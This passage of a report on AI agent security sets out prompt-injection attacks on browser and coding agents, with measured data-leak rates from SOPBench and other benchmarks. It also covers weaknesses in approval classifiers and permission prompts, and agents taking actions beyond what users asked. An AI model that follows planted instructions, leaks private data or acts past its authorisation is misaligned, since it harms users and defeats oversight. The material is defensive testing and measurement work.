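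Browsers have changed their warnings since then, so the percentages are out of date. The effect of familiarity is still a concern for agents, because their prompts are frequent and mostly concern harmless actions, whereas phishing warnings are rare and usually right.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

When Visual Studio Magazine (2026) ran small tests of VS Code's manual mode, the agent stopped for approval nine times in one task and 13 times in another, including each time it repeated a word count. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. Most of the requests were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

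To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research vendor give coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replace the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

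The testers were working in an environment set up for the study, so they had little to lose. Schechter and colleagues found that 63% of the people playing a role continued past the full-page warning, compared with 36% of those using their own bank accounts. Developers may therefore be more careful with their own projects than the 13.6% figure suggests. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the alternative. But the artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, because it was the same throughout.

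People added very little to the second model in this experiment. They refused only six commands that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the model alone. Both allowed the remaining 110.

Many users also turn off approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves shell commands automatically. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

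Sandboxing can reduce the number of approval prompts while still limiting what the agent can do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. If attention falls with each prompt, as the experiment suggests, users should give more attention to the prompts that remain.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

The User Alignment Critic checks each action that Chrome's agent proposes. Parker describes the process:

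1. The planner proposes an action, such as clicking a button.
2. The Critic, a separate model built with Gemini, receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content.
3. The Critic judges whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If it does, Chrome can carry it out.
4. If it doesn't, the Critic vetoes the action and sends feedback to the planner, which revises its plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

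The Critic sees only metadata, which protects it from planted text in the same way as the gate for Agent Origin Sets. If planted text leads the planner to open the user's webmail during a shopping task, the Critic compares that action with the user's request without reading the text that misled the planner. Parker presents this as a defence against hijacked goals and data leaks.

The Critic may miss errors that are visible only on the page. If a user asks for a medium blue T-shirt, clicking "Add to cart" appears to fit the request even if the button adds a large one. Parker doesn't specify what the metadata includes, so it is unclear whether the Critic could notice the error.

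*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) defines an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction and nobody else's, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. Its check uses the instruction, the action, the session's history and the current screen. A model given only metadata can probably judge whether an action contributes to the task, but it has less information about the consequences.

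Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives test results for the Critic. Google runs automated attacks against Chrome's agent and tracks how many succeed, but Parker doesn't report the rate.

### Published tests of a similar approver

Claude Code's auto mode restricts its second model in much the same way, and Anthropic has published error rates for it. The second model is a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tools' results, because planted text would arrive in them, and the agent's explanations, because they might lead the classifier to a bad decision. The classifier's first stage decides quickly and leans towards blocking, and its second stage reasons at more length about whatever the first flagged.

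| Test in early 2026 | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | harmful action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | harmful action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

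The classifier did worse on the 52 real cases when Anthropic also gave it the tools' results and the agent's explanations. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history. Asking the user would settle whether they had agreed, but adding more text from the project probably wouldn't.

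Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts about an action's effects, such as whether the code is going to a public or private repository. These facts add context while exposing the classifier to much less outside text. After these and other changes, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, which used the versions available in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with permission checks off, so the test provides little evidence of what the classifier added. The results are more informative for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, where the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% when an automatic reviewer handled approvals. However, Codex's full-access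 mode also removes limits on files and the network, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

Auto mode also lets edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, because developers can review them later. Project settings that can start a program therefore need separate protection.

### Which decisions can rest on approval

The case for asking users is that they know what they want. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must have been matters of taste, but they suggest that people do consider what the agent should do when asked. Judging a permission prompt for a shell command is harder because users have to work out what the command will do to the computer. Anthropic's experiment tested whether people could do this in projects that weren't their own, so it provides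 little evidence about how well they recognise a purchase they didn't want.

Asking the user for approval is therefore reasonable for infrequent decisions that depend on what the user wants and that a prompt can state plainly, such as buying a particular item at a given price or sending a message to a named person. Where possible, the host should use a fixed rule to decide when to ask. It should also fill in the price or recipient itself, because an agent's description may be wrong, as happened with the misidentified files in Wiz's tests. For the most serious actions, it is safer to have the user complete the last step than to have them click "Allow".

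Users are poorly suited to judging a long series of shell commands, or to approving every word an agent copies between two sites, as SOPGuard might require. A second model is better suited to approving routine actions inside a sandbox, where the user can recover if the model occasionally misses a harmful one. Neither kind of approval should be the only protection against something that must never happen, such as a build script reading a login key, because a sandbox can prevent that without anyone having to notice the attempt.

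Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March it described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully. Judging by the 1,053 testers, few people keep checking that carefully for long, so a team that wants careful review of its production changes should first remove as many of the other approval prompts as it safely can.

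## Testing whether the host's guarantees still hold

Anthropic measured how rarely people refuse a dangerous command by planting one and counting the refusals. A team can test a host similarly, by setting up a situation in which a guarantee should hold and counting how often it fails. Wang and colleagues tested the same-origin policy this way with SOPBench, a benchmark they published with SOPGuard in June 2026. It is a good example because they report separate rates for each combination of browser, model and page type.

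### A claim that one result can refute

"The browser keeps websites apart" is too vague to test. A testable version names the data, a place it must not reach, and any exceptions. One such claim is that after the agent reads an invented card number on one site, the number never appears in a field on another site unless the user has approved the transfer. A single unapproved appearance disproves this claim, even if nobody submits the form, because a page's scripts can read its fields.

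SOPBench tests such a claim in two situations. In a passive violation, the agent moves data between origins while carrying out an ordinary request, with no attacker involved. In a "proactive violation", text planted on the destination page prompts the agent to write private data there.

The tester should also write down which part of the product is supposed to enforce the claimed guarantee. If the browser's code enforces it, the result should be the same whatever the model does, but if only the model enforces it, the test can at best measure how often the guarantee holds.

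Running the test once with the agent switched off helps avoid blaming the agent for a fault in the host. A host that passes may still have undiscovered bugs. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes one that let a compromised page process trick Chrome into reading local files. It had been in the code for more than 13 years when Google found it using AI tools in early 2026.

### Invented data on isolated pages

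The test data should be harmless if it leaks and unmistakable wherever it turns up. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a study of how agents' defences work in combination, uses a canary token, a random string that occurs nowhere else. Each run gets a new token, two local servers that collect whatever the agent sends, and a snapshot of the project folder. If the token reaches the wrong server, the tester knows it leaked without trusting the agent's account of what it did. Changing the token for each run also prevents confusion if the agent remembers an old one.

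Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to create websites about invented people. The source pages, which hold the private data, come in ten categories:

- online shop
- bank
- airline
- email
- calendar
- messages
- human resources portal
- document workspace
- health insurance
- pharmacy

The destination pages imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. An attacker who owns a form controls everything on it, but one who comments on Reddit controls only the comment. The imitations let the researchers test both levels of control without sending anything to a live service.

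The equivalent for a code editor is a disposable project with a fake access key stored outside its folder, and for an operating system it is a spare account with a few marked files. Testers of a public product must also follow its maker's rules. An early-2025 version of Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* required researchers to target only their own computers and never try to access anyone else's data.

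### What the agent can reach

Before attempting any attack, the tester asks the agent for each piece of marked data and records the response, as the Washington browser audit did. The audit distinguishes between "does not" and "cannot", so any refusal shows only that the agent did not provide the data when asked, not that it cannot.

A refusal labelled "sandbox" doesn't necessarily show that the sandbox works. In several configurations in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, the program that runs the agent checks each tool call before passing it on, and it can reject a call before it reaches the sandbox. To test the sandbox itself, the tester has to make the same attempt with an ordinary program inside it.

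*Permission Denied* (2026), which grades coding agents, routinely runs small probe programs to check three operating-system limits before the agent starts. All network traffic must go through a proxy, the agent can write only to the project folder and a few working directories, and it runs as an ordinary user. If a required probe fails, the researchers discard the attempt as a set-up fault and start again in a fresh sandbox, so they never count a missing limit as misconduct by the agent.

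### If the model has already been misled

Most prompt injection tests measure whether the model follows the injected instructions. To learn what protection the host adds, a tester has to assume that the model has followed them and see what happens next. Roesner and Kohlbrenner framed their audit around this assumption, and the attack scripts in CELLMATE put it into practice.

A tester can do the same with any agent whose tools a script can call. The script attempts each forbidden action on the invented data, and the tester notes which attempts the host blocks. Conventional code usually produces the same result each time, so testing more tools, kinds of data and settings is more useful than repeating one case.

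A team should test the settings its own people use, because settings can switch a protection off. In *ParseGap* (2026), none of 83 test cases left a changed file while one Codex version's read-only sandbox was active, but some approval rules led Codex to run commands without that sandbox.

Outside testers can't replace the model in a closed product. The closest they can get is to tell the agent to copy invented data from one test site to another. If it does so without a confirmation prompt or a block, the host probably has no check on that route. This test is less informative when the host bases its limits on the user's request. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets, for example, are meant to allow a transfer between two sites that the user has named, so a successful copy reveals little. The tester then has to make a request that doesn't cover the transfer and wait for the model to attempt it anyway.

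### SOPBench's violation rates

SOPBench uses that last method and measures the whole attack, from planted text to leaked data. In each attack, the user first asks the agent to do a normal task on a source page, such as checking an order, which puts private data into the agent's history. The user then asks for something harmless, such as posting a comment, on a destination page that contains the planted text.

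Wang and colleagues tested 50 combinations of ten source categories and five destination categories. They ran each combination 100 times per model, with three models in each of the open-source browsers VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS. They did 45,000 runs with hand-written injections and another 45,000 with injections that software had refined over many attempts. Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas are closed products that a person has to operate by hand, so they got only three runs per combination, all with hand-written injections.

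A run counted as a violation only if the data written to the destination page exactly matched the data that the planted text asked for. These are the results for BrowserOS with GPT-5.4:

| Situation | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Clean pages visited one after the other | none seen |
| Clean page with another site's page embedded in a frame | 100% |
| Reddit-like page, hand-written injection | 3–42%, depending on the source |
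| Reddit-like page, refined injection | 31–73% |
| X-like page, hand-written injection | 27–71% |
| X-like page, refined injection | 43–83% |
| Form, hand-written injection | 81–100% |

The 100% rate for frames comes from one narrow test, the page-summary task. The researchers ran it only on BrowserOS, with three source and three destination categories, and all three models failed every time. Visiting clean pages one after another produced no violations, so the agent spread private data only when there was a frame or an attacker.

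Forms were probably so much worse than Reddit-like pages because forms exist to collect information. An agent asked to fill one in is already expected to enter personal details, so a planted request for a few more may not stand out, whereas an account number looks out of place in a comment on a discussion page.

The lowest figure in the table is the most suspect. It comes from attempts to move data from a human resources portal to a Reddit-like page. With the same browser and model, these succeeded 3% of the time with hand-written text and 49% with refined text. A team that tested only the hand-written text might have concluded that this route was nearly safe.

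Changing the model had a similar effect. On the same route with hand-written text, the rate was 3% with GPT-5.4, 48% with o3 and 61% with GPT-5.4-mini. BrowserOS warns the model about prompt injection in its standing instructions, but the unmodified browser doesn't check such transfers itself, so these rates reflect the models' behavior. Adding SOPGuard reduced the rate to zero for all three models. This suggests that if the result of this kind of test changes a lot when the tester swaps the model, the host isn't providing the guarantee.

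For the closed products, the rates for single combinations are too rough to compare, but the totals are informative. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the requested data in 99 of 150 runs, including 29 of the 30 runs on forms.

### How much three clean runs prove

The rates for single combinations are rough. With GPT-5.4 and a Discord-like destination, for example, Comet leaked data from the message pages in all three runs and from the document workspace in none of three. If the true leak rate were 50% for both, each of those results would still have a one-in-eight chance of occurring, so three runs of each are too few to conclude that Comet protects documents better than messages.

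The uncertainty is easy to calculate. If the true violation rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For three runs, this gives 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. A product that leaks data in 63% of runs will show no leaks in one of every twenty sets of three runs. For larger numbers of runs, 3/*n* is a good approximation.

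| Runs, all without a violation | Highest true rate compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The Washington audit records a "no" after as few as four failed attempts. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave four coding agents the same file of written rules and ran each condition 15 times, but acknowledges that this was not enough to reach a verdict. As the title suggests, the rules file it tested is only another prompt.

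A clean result should therefore be reported as "at most 3% in these conditions", and the conditions matter as much as the percentage. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) gives an upper limit of about 0.04% for the rate at which a filter wrongly flags harmless content, after no errors in 10,000 samples. It uses Wilson's method, which is slightly more cautious than the formula above. The paper notes that this baseline covers only the kind of content the filter was designed for, and it reports a separate test for everything else. An attacker can use kinds of content that were not tested, and can keep looking for a page that works.

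### What SOPBench may miss

The exact-match rule makes SOPBench's rates conservative, and the true leak rates could be well above those in the table. If the planted text asks for a customer's name, address and card number, and the agent writes only the name and address, this isn't a violation under the paper's definition. A rounded bank balance or a paraphrased medical note isn't a violation either, though both can reveal private information.

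Two separate counts would help, one for leaks of the complete data and one for leaks of any recognisable part of it. Giving every invented field a distinctive value makes partial leaks easier to find. A person or a second model has to judge paraphrases, which introduces a different kind of error. The rule is also hard to apply to the passive tests, because Wang and colleagues define a match by what the attacker asked for, and those tests have no attacker. It is therefore unclear exactly what counted as a match in them.

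Synthetic pages may be tidier than real ones, with fewer distractions for the agent and fewer places to hide text. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated some attacks on saved copies of real pages, and success rates did not fall sharply. For BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 and the same three source categories, hand-written injections succeeded 53% of the time on average on real X pages, compared with 43% on the imitations. On real forms the rate was 97% or 98%. (The paper lists Reddit as the third destination in this test but reports results for Google Forms.) This is decent evidence that the synthetic pages don't exaggerate the problem. But saved pages are static, while a live site may block the agent, log the user out or load something unexpected.

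SOPBench also covers only the movement of data. A team worried about cross-origin action forgery needs to test a second claim, for example that text on one site never causes a change to the user's account on another.

### Measuring what the limits cost

An agent that refuses every request has a violation rate of zero, so a violation rate is hard to interpret without the share of ordinary tasks that the same version of the product still completes. Wang and colleagues measured task completion with and without SOPGuard and found little difference. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* includes a configuration with a coarse sandbox partly to count the legitimate traffic that it blocks. Testers should also count approval prompts, since a task that succeeds after 15 interruptions has taken the user's time.

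*Aletheia* (2026) tests whether a coding agent needs each permission that a project's written rules request for it. The agent does the task once in a sandbox with all of those permissions, then repeats it in sandboxes that each lack one. If the task still succeeds without network access, for example, the agent probably didn't need that access.

This lets a team check least privilege, with two cautions. An agent may take a different route each time, so a permission it didn't need in one run may be necessary in the next. One permission can also substitute for another. If an agent can either download a library or copy it from a shared folder, it can still work when either permission is removed, but not when both are.

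### Repeating the tests, and Chrome's automated attacks

Test results for these products go out of date quickly, as one result for Chrome did during the Washington audit. A vendor can also change the model on its servers without changing the browser's version number. A team should therefore test on a schedule as well as after each visible update, and record the date, the model and every setting.

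Google continuously tests Chrome's agent. According to Parker, an automated system builds malicious websites in an isolated environment and tries to derail the agent with them. Security researchers wrote the first attacks, and language models produce variations. Google prioritizes routes that reach many people, such as advertisements and social media posts, and attacks that do lasting harm, such as making payments or stealing credentials. After an engineering change, developers use the attack success rate to check whether the agent has become easier to attack, and Chrome's automatic updates can then deliver a fix quickly.

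This is a sensible way to catch regressions, but the success rate depends on every layer of the product. If an update includes a model that resists injections better, the rate could fall even if the update also accidentally removed a check from the browser's code. The scripted tests would catch the missing check because they assume the model has been misled, so a team needs both kinds of test. It can hold back an update if even one scripted test fails.

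Small changes in a success rate are harder to detect. If an update raises the true rate from 3% to 10%, a team needs roughly 200 runs on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 runs on each, the two versions would often look alike.

### What vendors accept as a flaw

A tester who finds a missing check may struggle to convince anyone that it is a flaw. OpenAI declined the Washington researchers' report because it lacked a complete attack. Wang and colleagues' 99 leaks from Atlas followed within months. Those leaks used the agent's history rather than an embedded frame, so they don't settle whether OpenAI should have accepted the earlier report. They do show that it is unwise to wait for a working injection before treating a missing check as a flaw, since the injection was the easiest part to supply.

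In December 2025, Parker announced that Google's Chrome reward programme would pay up to $20,000 for reports that demonstrate breaches in the agent's security boundaries. The programme's early-2025 rules, written before agents, would have suited such reports badly. They offered up to $30,000 for a bypass of Site Isolation, but full rewards went only to bugs that needed no action by the user, and an attack on an agent nearly always begins with the user asking the agent for something.

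Google has since raised its standard of proof for Chrome bugs in general. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that in 2026 Google cut the base reward for memory errors to $500 and asked for short reports built around a reproducer, a test case that triggers the bug, because AI tools had made long write-ups effortless. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google raised rewards in October. Medium-severity bugs that don't involve memory now earn $2,000, and high-impact ones up to $20,000. Gangwar's article doesn't mention agents, so anyone planning to report an agent flaw should read the current rules first.

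Prompt injections are hard to reproduce reliably. If one works 3% of the time and the vendor tries it 20 times, there is a 54% chance that every attempt fails. A report is more convincing if it first demonstrates the missing check with a scripted or openly instructed agent, which should work every time, and then separately gives the injection's success rate and the number of runs.

Flaws in ordinary code have an easier path to a fix. In one case from early 2026, a browser extension with few permissions could insert code into Chrome's Gemini panel and gain the panel's access to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone, all without manipulating the model. Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini’s camera, mic, and file access* (2026) reports that the flaw received a CVE number and a high severity rating, and that a fix came in January. An agent that carries data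 between sites can do comparable harm, but a vendor may classify that as a weakness of the model and leave the browser unchanged.

### Tests for editors and operating systems

Published tests of agents in editors and operating systems mostly measure how the model behaves. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) tried prompt injections on Cursor and on GitHub Copilot in VS Code, and reported success rates of up to 84.1%. The models often complied and the settings in use allowed it, but the paper didn't test any of the editor's security boundaries separately. Both products have changed considerably since the tests.

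*V³AST-Bench* (2026) scores coding agents by inspecting the real project folder after the task. In one example, the user asked the agent to rename some files with a preinstalled tool that had a hidden side effect. The agent tried the tool on copies in a temporary folder, and the copies looked fine. But the tool could still reach the real folder, where the evaluator found ten junk files, even though the renaming had passed every check. In another run, the agent confined the tool properly, saw the junk files appear and renamed the files another way. Nothing in the host stopped the tool in the first run, so the difference came from the agent's choices.

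According to *OSGuard* (2026), the 2025 desktop benchmark OS-Harm, by Kuntz and colleagues, covers deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model. OSGuard's own desktop tasks involve no malice and test whether the agent handles an ordinary request safely. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) introduces OS-BLIND, a desktop benchmark in which the user's request is always harmless but carrying it out may cause harm, as when the document to be forwarded contains confidential credentials. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) combines a desktop with isolated copies of web platforms, so a tester can follow an attack from a web page to the user's files without endangering a real site.

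In the OS-BLIND example, the user's account is allowed to read the document and send email, so the operating system has no rule to enforce. A perfect score would mean that the tested model declined, but it would not show whether the next model would decline or what the operating system would have blocked.

| Test | What it examines | Host's guarantee or model's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| *Your AI, My Shell* | whether injections succeed in two editors | model's conduct, under the editor's settings |
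| *V³AST-Bench* | the real project folder after a coding task | model's conduct |
| OS-Harm | misuse, injection and misbehaviour on a desktop | model's conduct |
| *RedTeamCUA* | attacks that cross between web and desktop | model's conduct |
| OS-BLIND and *OSGuard* | harm that arises from harmless requests | model's conduct |
| *Permission Denied* | agents working under operating-system limits | both, because probes check the limits separately |
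| *ParseGap* | what a coding agent authorises and what then runs | the agent software's checks and sandbox |

The model benchmarks are still useful to someone securing a host, since they indicate how often the host's limits will have to stop an attack that the model fails to resist. RedTeamCUA's environment could probably be used to test hosts too, if a script replaced the model and the tester added limits for the script to try to get past.

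RedTeamCUA and OS-BLIND both build on OSWorld, an Ubuntu-based desktop environment, so they can't show whether macOS keeps an agent out of a protected folder, or whether an agent running under a separate Windows account can read the user's profile. A team can test those limits without a model by starting a small program from the agent's own terminal and checking whether it can read a file that contains a canary token.
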